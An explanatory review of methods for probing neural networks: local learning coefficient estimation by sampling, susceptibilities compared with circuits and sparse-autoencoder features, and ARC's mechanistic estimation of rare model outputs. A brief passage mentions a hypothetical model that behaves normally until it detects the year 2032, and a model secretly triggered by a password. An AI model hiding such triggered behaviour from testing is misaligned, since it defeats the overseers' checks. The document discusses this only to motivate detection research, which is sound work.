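The benchmark shows that local sampling can measure degenerate geometry in networks as large as a small language model. It doesn't provide an error bar for transformers, because a transformer's loss may be degenerate in ways that a linear network's can't be. In a deep linear network, the LLC is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of optimal weights. For other networks, this value is only an upper bound. For example, the loss w⁴ has one such direction, so the bound is 1/2, but its LLC is 1/4. Hitchcock and Hoogland warn readers to allow for this difference when extrapolating from their results.

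The underlying theory is also less secure for real data, where Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether one of its main technical conditions is reasonable. The linear networks are guaranteed to meet that condition because they learn from data that some setting of their weights explains perfectly.

Hitchcock and Hoogland also tried SGLD and RMSProp-SGLD on a four-layer transformer trained on ordinary text. They estimated the LLC of individual attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, at many points during training. The true values are unknown, so they checked whether the estimates agreed across step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003. For the head they show, RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves over a wider range of step sizes and had fewer spikes in the loss. With SGLD the curves changed with the step size, so most of them must be wrong, although some looked plausible. Even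 consistent estimates can be wrong, because a sampler can make the same error at every step size.

Researchers therefore mostly compare LLCs within one network or one set of training runs. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with different settings and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. A constant bias would not affect this pattern, but one that changed with the training settings could, since the team tuned the sampler once for each set of runs.

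### Settings that change the answer

Lau and colleagues consider step size the most important setting. They used ε = 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 10,000 steps for networks of about 1,000 weights, but ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 50,000 steps for those of about 100 million. To check the step size, they calculate how often a Metropolis-Hastings rule would accept the steps, without rejecting any, and aim for 90% to 95%. (They advise longer steps when acceptance is too low, but this must be a slip, since shorter steps raise acceptance.)

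In the runs on the largest networks, the localisation strength γ has little effect on how far a chain moves in flat directions. A weight in a perfectly flat direction drifts about √(50,000ε), or 0.03. The penalty with γ = 1 would allow a standard deviation of 1, and it would take about 100 million steps to have much effect. The size of the neighbourhood therefore depends on the length of the run. Hitchcock and Hoogland consider the region a chain effectively covers central to explaining why these samplers work.

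A strong penalty can still spoil the estimate, depending on the temperature. For the loss hw², exact sampling gives

λ̂ = nβh / (2nβh + γ).

With h = 0.1 and γ = 10, the estimate is 0.50 when nβ is 72,000 but 0.19 when nβ is 30. An nβ of 30 is a realistic temperature setting. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) chose it in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* after trying a range of settings, but with a much weaker penalty of γ = 0.01. They ran eight chains of 4,000 steps and dropped the first 2,500 steps of each, using plots of the loss to judge when it had levelled off.

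Temperature also sets the scale at which the estimate reflects the shape of the loss. The average rise in loss is λ̂/(nβ), so the chain climbs higher when nβ is small. For example, the loss 0.1w² + w⁴ is nearly quadratic close to its minimum and nearly quartic further away. Its LLC is 1/2, and exact sampling gives 0.50 at nβ = 72,000 but about 0.33 at nβ = 30. The lower figure correctly describes the loss at the larger scale, but it isn't the LLC, which is defined in the limit of small δ.

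Sampling settings can vary widely even within one study. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports five experiments with step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003, γ of 1 or 5, and 400 to 2,000 steps. The run with the largest step size would spread to a standard deviation of about 0.45 per weight in a flat direction, and the run with the smallest would spread to about 0.14. LLCs from runs that explore such different neighbourhoods aren't directly comparable.

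An estimate can be negative if the chain finds weights with lower loss than w₀. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, a study of a very small network, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) saw chains fall to a lower-loss state. Shorter steps reduced the problem but required longer chains. The researchers chose step sizes by hand so that most chains in each group passed a check for this kind of failure. Lau and colleagues removed negative and diverging runs by hand from their image-classifier results, and say these were too rare to change the curves. However, removing failed runs biases a comparison between kinds of minimum if failures are more common at some kinds than others.

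### Objections to the LLC

Some critics question what even an accurate estimate of the LLC means. In 2023 Joar Skalse argued that it is tautological to explain neural networks' preference for simple functions by their preference for a low LLC, because the LLC depends on how the network represents functions.

Lau and colleagues accept this and give an example of their own, a model with one weight w between 0 and 1 that computes w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0, the error grows as w⁸ and the loss as w¹⁶, so the lookup table has an LLC of 1/16. Near w = 1, the loss grows as (1 − w)², so the identity function has an LLC of 1/2. By this measure, the lookup table is simpler than the identity function. They suspect that real neural networks behave less arbitrarily, since their weights work more like a program than like a dial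 between two fixed functions, but leave this as an open question.

Whether SGLD converges to reasonable values in a practical amount of time is a separate issue. A forum comment, *We have pretty robust measurements of complexity of algorithms from SLT*, says that researchers have checked this extensively. It also says that in a project on networks that learn modular addition, the LLC closely matched the known complexity of both memorising and generalising solutions. This is useful evidence from outside linear networks, but the task is simple enough for researchers to understand the solutions completely.

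A reader of Hoogland and van Wingerden's 2023 post *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* doubted that knowing the LLC improves uncertainty estimates much, because directions in weight space are neither interchangeable nor independent. The same objection applies to using the LLC to test a sampler. The estimator uses only the mean loss, so errors in different directions can cancel. For example, if a chain's variance were 10% too high in half the directions and 10% too low in the other half, its LLC would still be exactly right. These errors matter for methods that use finer detail from the samples, such as susceptibilities, which are covariances.

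### What a local chain leaves out

A local chain can't show how other networks that fit the same data behave. Researchers even treat it as a fault when a chain escapes the region around the trained weights, w₀. A chain in Chen and colleagues' study moved to a lower-loss state, as a global sampler should, but this ruined the local estimate. Running more chains from w₀ doesn't help, and R-hat can't detect regions that all of them miss. Paths of low loss may connect w₀ to quite different networks, but a chain whose weights drift by only 0.03 won't get far along them.

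Running separate chains around several trained networks gives a description of each neighbourhood, but not their relative probabilities. In the theory behind the LLC, the posterior probability near w₀ is roughly proportional to

exp(−n Lₙ(w₀)) · n^(−λ).

With a million examples and a local learning coefficient (LLC) of λ = 1,000, a 1% error in λ changes this probability by a factor of 10⁶⁰. An LLC estimate accurate enough to follow changes during training is therefore far too imprecise to show which of two networks is more typical of the posterior.

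## Do sampled weights point to the same structure as circuits and features?

Researchers can check local sampling against evidence from inside the network. Susceptibilities suit this purpose because they use finer detail from the samples than the LLC does. They measure how the loss on a single token varies with the overall loss as one part of the network changes. If grouping a network's parts by their susceptibilities gives the same groups as methods that don't use sampling, the samples probably carry information about how the network works.

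### Circuits, ablation and features

A circuit is a part of a network that is enough to produce a particular behaviour. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) defines it as a set of components, such as attention heads, and the connections between them. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated text. If a passage has already mentioned "Marie Curie" and the word "Marie" appears again, the circuit predicts "Curie". A previous-token head in an early layer records the preceding token at each position. An induction head in a later layer uses this record to attend to the position just after the earlier "Marie", and copies the token there.

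Ablation tests whether a component matters. The researcher replaces its output with zero or an average value and measures how much the predictions change. A large effect shows that the network depends on the component. A small effect is harder to interpret, because another component may take over the same job. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) points out that the result also depends on the replacement value, which components the researcher removes together, and how the researcher measures the output.

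A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite a vector of another network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Researchers call these directions features and label each one by the text that activates it, such as closing brackets in code. A feature shows that the network's activations distinguish some kind of text, but not that the network uses the distinction, since networks can carry information that plays no part in their predictions. To test whether it does, a researcher has to remove or change the feature and measure the effect. The list of features also depends on the autoencoder's size and training, so it is not a definitive account of what the network represents.

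### How to estimate a susceptibility

The susceptibility of a component C to a token y in a context x is

χ = −Cov[φ_C(w), ℓ(w) − L(w)].

The covariance is over weights w sampled from the localised posterior. Here ℓ(w) is the loss on that token in that context, L(w) is the average loss over all text, and φ_C(w) is the rise in average loss when only the weights in C change from their trained values.

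Suppose four draws change one head and raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. On the same draws, the loss on "Curie" exceeds the average loss by 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. The covariance is 0.0325, so the susceptibility is −0.0325. The changes that raise the average loss most also raise the loss on "Curie" furthest above the average, which suggests that the head helps to predict "Curie". A positive susceptibility suggests that the head makes the prediction less likely, for example by favouring a different token.

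The same number is also proportional to how much the average of φ_C would change if the training data contained slightly more of that token in that context. Researchers can therefore use samples around one network to predict how a small change in the data would affect the posterior, without retraining.

Baker and colleagues estimate susceptibilities as follows:

1. Run SGLD from the trained weights with everything outside C held fixed. Call these draws S_C.
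2. Run SGLD again with all the weights free to move. Call these draws S_all.
3. At every draw, compute the average loss and the loss on each token of interest.
4. Subtract the average of φ_C × (ℓ − L) over S_C from the average of φ_C over S_C times the average of ℓ − L over S_all.

One set of draws serves every token, but each component needs its own. A network with 16 heads needs 17 sets.

The estimate is not quite a covariance, because the last average comes from a different set of draws. The extra part includes the average of ℓ − L over S_all, multiplied by a constant that differs between heads. This average is the same for every head and is largest for tokens whose loss rises most when the whole network changes. Every head's susceptibilities therefore share a common pattern that doesn't depend on what the head does.

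Replacing φ_C in this covariance with the loss on a test example gives a Bayesian influence function, which estimates how giving one training example more weight would change the loss on the test example. If weight changes that raise the loss on the training example also tend to raise it on the test example, training more on the first should lower the loss on the second.

### The induction circuit in a small transformer

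Baker and colleagues tested susceptibilities on a transformer with 3 million weights. It has two layers of eight attention heads each, with no other processing layers, and was trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text and code. Earlier work on the same network had identified its induction circuit, which consists of three heads in the first layer and two in the second.

They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of the Pile's subsets. For each layer, they arranged the susceptibilities in a table with a row for every token and a column for every head. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of heads along which the tokens vary most.

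The first component weights all the heads about equally and explains 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. It is high for word endings, repeated text and closing brackets, and low for the starts of words and for spaces. Baker and colleagues interpret this as the network having learned where words begin and end. Some of it may instead come from the common pattern in the estimator, because the loss can rise most on easily predicted tokens when the whole network changes.

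The second component explains only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it separates the induction circuit exactly, with positive weights for all five circuit heads and negative weights for the other eleven. In the data, it contrasts repeated token pairs with word endings. Baker and colleagues conclude that the circuit promotes the repeated continuation while the other heads suppress it.

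This is unlikely to be luck. If the signs were random, with at least one head of each sign in each layer, the correct split would appear about once in 16,000 attempts. The circuit heads also had positive weights in three more networks trained from different random starts, although the circuit consisted of different heads in those networks.

Two other checks give weaker evidence. Drawing new samples of tokens barely changed the components, but that tests the choice of text rather than weights. A separate analysis of susceptibilities over training also distinguished the induction heads from the other second-layer heads, but it used the same sampling method, so errors in that method could affect both analyses.

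A third component was related to brackets, but less clearly. Five heads had positive weights, and ablation had previously linked three of them to predicting closing brackets.

Baker and colleagues call the quality of the sampling their main limitation. They say that the effect of SGLD's settings on susceptibilities is poorly understood, and that averaging over several chains only partly compensates for correlated draws. Even a biased sampler can find the right groups of heads if it preserves the differences between them, so the result is stronger evidence for the grouping than for the size of any one susceptibility.

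### Clusters of tokens in Pythia-14M

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million weights, trained on the Pile. They took 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 subsets, 780,000 in total, and estimated each token's susceptibility for 32 components. They also removed the pattern common to all the components.

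They linked each token to the 45 tokens with the most similar susceptibilities, then searched this network for clusters with low conductance, the bottleneck measure introduced earlier for Markov chains. A low-conductance cluster has many links between its own tokens and few to tokens outside it.

The search found 510 clusters. One contains "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. Others separate multiplication asterisks from formatting asterisks, and opening quotation marks from closing ones. Gordon and colleagues checked 30 random clusters and found that in most of them, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples. The clusters average 976 tokens each and together cover about 64% of the sample.

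Gordon and colleagues then measured the conductance of the same clusters using susceptibilities from five larger Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion weights. It stayed well below 1 in every model, while random sets of tokens scored about 1. Random sets are a weak baseline, though, because a set containing every closing bracket might also score well below 1, since the models probably treat closing brackets alike. When they repeated the search on the larger models, they found only 241 to 358 clusters. They suggest that sampling may be harder in larger models, or that these models respond to so many data patterns that the clusters blur together.

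### What counts as a match

Gordon and colleagues report that 259 of the 510 clusters, or 50.8%, match an SAE feature. The features came from a different model, Pythia-70M, because no trained autoencoders were available for Pythia-14M. The comparison used 32,768 features from each of three layers, or 98,304 in all.

For each cluster, they took up to 30 examples and ran Pythia-70M on about 60 tokens of text around each one. A feature counted as active if its value at the cluster's token was at least 0.1 and among the top 10% in that stretch of text. It matched the cluster if it was active in at least 80% of the examples. They then tested the matching features on 20 other clusters. Almost all of these features were active less than 5% of the time there, so the matches do not come from features that are active everywhere.

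Pure chance isn't a serious worry either. A feature active at random in 10% of examples would reach 24 out of 30 about three times in 10¹⁹. But a feature could match a cluster for a trivial reason, because the tokens in a cluster have something in common. The tokens in an average cluster are about as varied as two to three and a half equally common ones, so one or two tokens dominate many clusters. A feature that only detects the word "will" would match a cluster made up mostly of "will". Gordon and colleagues don't say how often a feature would match groups formed by a simple rule, such as grouping tokens that have the same spelling and the same preceding token. Without that figure, we can't tell how much of the 50.8% reflects more than simple rules like these.

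The timing of the measurement makes trivial matches more likely. A susceptibility concerns how the network predicts a token before reading it, but Gordon and colleagues measured the features at the token itself, after the network had read it. A feature can therefore be active because the token is a closing bracket, even if the network used something different to predict that bracket.

The 251 unmatched clusters, half of the total, aren't necessarily false. Pythia-14M may make distinctions that Pythia-70M represents differently or in another layer. A cluster may also correspond to a combination of features, because several features are usually active on each token while the search assigns a token to at most one cluster. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into the match rate for this reason. Some unmatched clusters could still be artefacts of sampling or of the search.

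In the other direction, at most 259 of the 98,304 features (0.3%) matched a cluster. Many features are probably duplicates or too rare to form a cluster in 780,000 tokens, but the comparison gives no evidence that the clusters cover most of what the network represents.

### Agreement that comes from the text

Both methods could find the same groups because the groups are in the text. Gordon and colleagues' own theory suggests this. It writes a token's susceptibility as a sum over data patterns,

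χ = Σ (how strongly the token follows pattern k) × (how strongly the network responds to pattern k) − constant.

The first factor depends only on the text. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar first factors, and so similar susceptibilities, in any network that responds to those patterns. An SAE trained on a different network that learned from the same text would probably find many of the same groups, so the match is evidence that both networks learned the pattern, but not that both methods found the same mechanism.

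The clusters could also appear even if the sampler draws weights from the wrong distribution. All the susceptibilities for a component come from the same 400 draws, so two tokens get similar susceptibilities if their losses rise and fall together on those draws.

Gordon and colleagues tested this by replacing the SGLD draws with loss-independent Gaussian noise around the trained weights. The same search still found 288 clusters, though they were less varied and smaller, averaging 567 tokens. Different components gave more similar results, and opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate groups. Sampling guided by the loss therefore adds detail, but the search finds more than half as many clusters without it. Comparing the 288 clusters with SAE features would show how much of the match depends on sampling from the posterior.

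### Changing the training data

Predicting the effect of an intervention is a harder test than agreeing with existing patterns. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) used susceptibilities to choose changes to the training data that would make a network develop a stronger or weaker induction circuit.

They measured each token's position along the second component, where repeated pairs have strongly negative values. They then retrained the small transformer, weighting each token's loss according to that position. Tokens above 0 kept a weight of 1, tokens below −2 got a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 depending on the experiment, and tokens in between got intermediate weights. In the experiment with a weight of 4, a token at −1 got a weight of 2.5.

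They trained four networks at each setting and checked for induction heads by measuring where each head directs its attention, which requires no weight sampling. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and worked more strongly. Ordinary training usually produced one induction head and sometimes two, while a weight of 4 often produced three.

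The prediction was correct, but a simpler method might have produced it too. Induction heads learn from repeated text, so removing repeated text from training should weaken them. A rule that finds repeated token pairs could select many of the same tokens without sampling. Comparing the two methods would show what susceptibilities add.

Wang and Murfet's other experiment is less open to this objection. They trained small transformers to recognise correctly nested brackets, using examples that also fit a simpler rule, which accepts any sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which follow the simpler rule but are not nested, so testing a trained network on them shows which rule it learned.

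The researchers measured susceptibilities around networks that had learned each rule and looked for the training examples on which the susceptibilities differed most. They then generated similar examples and added them to the data in two versions, one meant to raise the LLC of the nested solution and the other that of the equal-count solution. Raising one solution's LLC should shift the posterior towards the other solution.

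They trained 100 networks on each version. Average accuracy on the withheld sequences was 31% with the original data. It fell to 0.4% with the examples designed to work against nesting, and all 100 of those networks learned the equal-count rule. It rose to 50% with the examples designed to work against equal counting.

Both changes went in the intended direction, but only one happened for the predicted reason. The first set of examples raised the LLC of the nested solutions and left the others almost unchanged, as planned. The second set was supposed to raise the LLC of the equal-count solutions, but it lowered the LLC of both kinds, and more so for the nested ones. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data may have been too large for a method based on very small changes. Two predictions about direction would also both be right by chance one time in four. The experiment therefore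 shows that susceptibilities can help find influential training examples, but it gives weaker support to the theory of why those examples matter.

### When the methods disagree

Baker and colleagues compared susceptibility and ablation on individual tokens, for two heads on computer code and mathematics problems. They found a negligible correlation between a token's susceptibility and the rise in its loss after removing the head. They also found no simple relation between susceptibilities and the direct effect of a head's output on each token's score. They take the low correlation with ablation as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information.

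Sampling noise could also produce this result. A researcher could check by repeating the estimates with independent chains. If the susceptibilities change between chains, the sampler is the cause. If they stay the same, the methods probably measure different things. That would not be surprising, because ablation makes one large change to a head, while a susceptibility averages over many smaller changes and compares the token's loss with the average loss.

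Susceptibilities and ablation can also disagree about a whole component for several reasons. If a head has strong susceptibilities but removing it does little, another head may be compensating, and removing both would test this. If removing a head does a lot of damage but its susceptibilities are weak, the sampling chains may have moved too little, or the effect may appear only with a large change. Repeating the ablation with a different replacement value would test whether its result is robust. Neither method is reliable enough to settle the disagreement alone.

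Ji and colleagues, from a different group than the one behind the three susceptibility studies, compared the shape of the loss with a circuit they had identified by intervention. They studied how Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion weights, matches brackets, and followed 144 components through 154 stages of training. Their main measure was the total curvature of the loss around each component's weights, and they did not use susceptibilities.

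Changes in curvature from one stage to the next tracked changes in the effect of intervening on the component, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51. Much of this correlation came from a trend across the whole network, so it is weaker evidence of which particular component is changing. Some of the study's other measures were more specific to individual components. The curvature that two components share also tracked how far the effect of removing both differed from the effects of removing each separately.

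They also found that at this scale the usual sampler, SGLD, moved each weight by several times its own size under standard settings, so the draws describe networks that make different predictions from the trained one. The studies by Baker and Gordon used a penalty of γ = 300, which lets a weight that the loss doesn't constrain spread to a standard deviation of about 0.06. Such a weight with a trained value of 0.02 would typically move by about three times its size.

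A stronger penalty keeps the predictions the same, but Ji and colleagues report that the draws then reflect only the penalty, not the loss. The same is true of the Gaussian-noise test, where clusters still appeared but no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks.

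## Can reading a network's internals estimate its behaviour better than sampling?

Researchers use susceptibilities, which are estimated from sampled weights, to study a network's internal structure. They have also tried the reverse, using the structure to estimate how often the network will behave in a certain way. This would be most useful for behaviour too rare to turn up in a test. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Sampling its outputs on today's inputs would show nothing wrong, but the mechanism that detects the date must be in its weights.

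### Four estimators on small language models

Wu and Hilton made the first direct comparison of the two approaches. They used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight distributions of random prompts, including hexadecimal strings, Python code, English words and Spanish tokens. For each combination, they picked 256 target tokens (fewer in two cases) that the model ranks first on a random prompt with probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the model to estimate these probabilities, while the reference values came from 2³² runs. To avoid tailoring the methods to the test, they developed them on four of the distributions and finalised them before trying the other four.

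Two of the methods are the importance samplers from the first section, one that treats each position separately and one that uses a Markov chain. The chain version replaces one token at a time, using the gradient to guide its choice. It used 32 chains of 3,072 steps and discarded the first third of each, so it had about 50% more runs than the other methods. Either sampler gives an estimate of zero if it finds no prompts that produce the target token.

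Wu and Hilton call the other two methods activation extrapolation. Both run the model on ordinary random prompts, fit a distribution to its activations or output scores, and use it to estimate the probability of events that may never occur in the sample. The simpler method measures how far the target token's score falls below the highest score on each prompt. It assumes these gaps are normally distributed and calculates how often the target token would score highest.

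The other, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the final vector of 512 activations, from which the model computes every token's score:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random prompts and record the vector for each.
2. Choose a direction that matters a lot for the target token. Split each vector into a part along that direction and a remainder, in such a way that the two are uncorrelated.
3. Combine every first part with every remainder, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial vectors.
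4. Calculate the share of these for which the target token would have the highest score. Sorting the first parts avoids going through every combination.

Suppose the model outputs the target token only when the first part and the remainder are both unusually large, and each is large enough on one prompt in 1,000. If they are independent, this happens on one prompt in a million, so 65,536 direct draws will probably contain no example. But those draws will contain about 66 first parts and 66 remainders that are large enough. Pairing every first part with every remainder gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 4,300, or one in a million, produce the token. This estimate is right only if the two parts are independent, and uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

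Wu and Hilton's main score for an estimate q of a true probability p is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives average scores over the eight distributions. The last column shows the factor by which estimates for the four-layer model are typically wrong, calculated from their second measure, the squared error of the logarithm.

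| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Typical factor of error, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14 |
| Bell curve fitted to the score gap | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, Markov chain | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5 |

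The constant guess represents direct sampling, which would usually find no examples and so couldn't distinguish between targets. This is slightly unfair to sampling at the top of the range, where 65,536 draws would include at least one example about half the time.

Importance sampling did best, followed by activation extrapolation. Both beat direct sampling, although the simple extrapolation method that fits a bell curve barely did. The Metropolis–Hastings importance sampler had its clearest lead on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models depend more on combinations of tokens, which the other importance sampler ignores. The ranking also varied with the input distribution. On Spanish tokens, an extrapolation method called quadratic logit decomposition beat the Metropolis–Hastings sampler for all three models.

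All these methods would probably do worse in practice. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula they had fitted to other target tokens with known probabilities. Someone estimating the chance of a real catastrophe wouldn't have equally rare events with known probabilities to fit the formula to.

Quadratic logit decomposition improved with many more prompts, but it levelled off at a worse score than the importance samplers. Random error would have kept shrinking, which suggests that the assumption of independence limits the method.

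### The matching sampling principle

Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has since made outperforming sampling its main research goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out the matching sampling principle, a conjecture about mechanistic estimates. Researchers deduce these estimates from a network's weights and structure instead of from its outputs on random inputs.

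Suppose we want a network's average output over random inputs x in a given context c. According to the principle, every architecture has an estimator that works for any setting of the weights, if it also receives a suitable explanation of how the network works. For any tolerance ε, the estimator meets three conditions:

1. It takes no longer than running the network about 1/ε² times.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the variance of the output.
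3. It is mechanistic.

With ε = 0.01, the estimator can take about as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its mean squared error can be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance, which is the error from averaging 10,000 independent runs. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights and doesn't have to make sense to people. The context is included because without it there would be only one average to estimate, and the explanation could simply contain the answer.

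Ordinary sampling already meets the first two conditions, so only the third, that the estimator be "mechanistic", could exclude it. ARC has no formal definition of that term but gives an example. Suppose a rough calculation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the estimator checks 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should give 100/2ⁿ, because nothing it has identified in the network's structure implies that the unchecked inputs behave like the checked ones. If the network does output 1 on every input, the explanation has to show why.

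*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, describes the rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. The rule applies to individual neurons as well as whole networks, but it still allows an estimator to examine randomly chosen parts. Quadratic logit decomposition would break the rule because it assumes that the activations on the sampled prompts are typical.

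Without a definition, nobody can prove or refute the principle in general, although researchers can test it in particular cases. It is a bold conjecture. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, point out that a broad version of it would let someone estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who worked with Hilton on the earlier study.)

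The principle is limited to matching sampling because some behaviour may have no explanation. Suppose only ten input bits affect the output, and their 1,024 combinations give outputs of 0 or 1 in no particular pattern. In the time it takes to run the network 512 times, a mechanistic estimator can check half the combinations and assume the rest average 0.5. Its estimate of the average output is typically off by about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 512 random draws. ARC expects much larger gains on trained networks, which have more structure to use.

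There may be a good explanation that no one can find. ARC therefore also proposes a stronger version of the principle, in which a second algorithm builds the explanation during training and takes about as long as the training itself.

### Three one-in-a-million conditions

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) illustrates the possible gain from reading a network's internals with a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and an analysis of the network shows the conditions are independent. The probability that the detector reports a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Direct sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs, but ARC says about three million are enough to estimate the three separate rates.

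Three million inputs are too few to estimate the product reliably. With a million draws for each condition, any given condition has about a 37% chance of never appearing. At least one of the three therefore goes unseen about 75% of the time, which makes the estimated product zero. Measuring each rate to within about 10% takes 100 million draws, or 300 million for all three. That is still a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸, so the example works if three million is replaced with 300 million.

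The assumption of independence matters far more. If the three conditions always occur together, the catastrophe has the same one-in-a-million rate as each of them, which is a trillion times the estimate.

A much weaker link can also make the estimate far too low. Suppose one input in a billion triggers all three conditions at once, and they are otherwise independent. Each condition's rate rises by only 0.1%, but the probability of a catastrophe becomes about 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. Among 1,000 inputs that meet the first condition, only about one would also meet the other two, and finding those 1,000 inputs takes a billion draws. A sample of practical size can't rule out such a link, so evidence for independence has to come from a correct analysis of the network and its inputs.

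Sampling usually underestimates how often rare events occur, often putting the rate at zero, because it can miss them entirely. A structural estimate can cover cases that nobody has seen, but it may be too high or too low where its assumptions are false. Drawing more samples eventually corrects the sampling error, but rerunning a structural calculation doesn't correct a false assumption.

Wu and Hilton describe a case where using a model's structure gives a better estimate than sampling. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code. It is computationally infeasible to find an input that produces a particular code, so an importance sampler would estimate its probability as zero. Treating the code as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. But if someone had altered the model to output that code whenever the input contained a certain password, this estimate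 could also be far too low.

Direct sampling can show that a structural estimate of a tiny probability is far too low, but it cannot confirm the estimate. A single catastrophe among a million random inputs would be overwhelming evidence against a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A million inputs without a catastrophe would only show that the probability is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶, which does not distinguish 10⁻¹⁸ from 10⁻⁹.

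### Wide networks with random weights

The clearest success for mechanistic estimation so far is on untrained networks. In May 2026, Wu and colleagues showed how to use the weights of one such network to estimate its average output more accurately than sampling can with the same amount of computation. They studied multilayer perceptrons, in which each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple function, such as ReLU, to each result. The weights are random, and the average is over all inputs, which are lists of independent standard normal numbers.

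The method, cumulant propagation, passes a summary of the whole input distribution through the network instead of individual inputs. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order measure departures from a bell curve and are zero for a normal distribution. The basic procedure is as follows:

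1. Choose K, the highest order of cumulant to track.
2. Start with the cumulants of the inputs. Every variance is 1, and all the others are 0.
3. At each multiplication by weights, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones. This step adds no error of its own.
4. At each ReLU, approximate the function with a polynomial and use it to estimate the cumulants of the result, leaving out the higher-order terms.
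5. At the last layer, return the estimated means.

The error comes from treating a unit's input as normally distributed when it isn't. For example, when two independent standard normal numbers each pass through a ReLU, each result has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. Suppose a unit in the next layer adds 0.8 times the first result to −0.6 times the second. The sum has mean 0.2 × 0.399 = 0.080 and variance (0.64 + 0.36) × 0.341 = 0.341. Treating the sum as normally distributed gives an average of 0.275 after another ReLU, which is 15% higher than the exact answer of 0.239.

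The error arises because a sum of only two such results is far from a bell curve. In a wide network, each unit sums hundreds of results, so the total is much closer to a bell curve. Tracking third-order cumulants also helps, because they measure how lopsided the distribution is.

The covariance between two different units is typically about 1/√n or smaller, so terms that contain high powers of it are tiny in a wide network. But a unit's own variance doesn't shrink with width, so Wu and colleagues had to correct separately for terms that involve the same unit more than once. The mean squared error fell roughly as 1/nᴷ with this correction, but stopped falling as the network got wider when they left it out.

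For a network of width n with a fixed number of layers, the best version of the method provably reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the method's advantage grows with the width. The proof requires ε² to be about 1/n² or smaller, and it covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLU.

The experiments did use ReLU, and their reference values came from 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs. At width 256, using as many arithmetic operations as sampling, the best versions had a mean squared error about 1,000 times lower than sampling for two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower for four. For eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once K reached 4. The comparison doesn't measure running time, and Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the code, which nobody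 has seriously optimised, is often slower than sampling.

Cumulant propagation also did well on rare events. For networks with four hidden layers, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a unit's value exceeds 3, which turns the average into a probability. Using about as much computation as 5,695 direct samples, the method had a relative error under 30% for probabilities near 2 × 10⁻⁶. With that many samples, direct sampling would return zero about 99% of the time. Cumulant propagation beat the other methods they tested until the probability fell to nearly 2 × 10⁻⁸.

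### Why training breaks the guarantees

The guarantees hold on average over random weights, but training adjusts the weights to improve performance, so it can create patterns that cumulant propagation leaves out. For example, suppose five quantities are each +1 or −1, where the first four are independent coin flips and the fifth is their product. The product of all five is then always +1, but any four of them are independent, so the cumulants up to fourth order are the same as for five independent flips.

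Suppose a network outputs 1 when that product is positive and 0 otherwise. An estimator that tracks only four orders would put the network's average output at 0.5, when the true average is 1. Random weights in a wide network are very unlikely to create such a strong pattern, but training might if the pattern lowered the loss.

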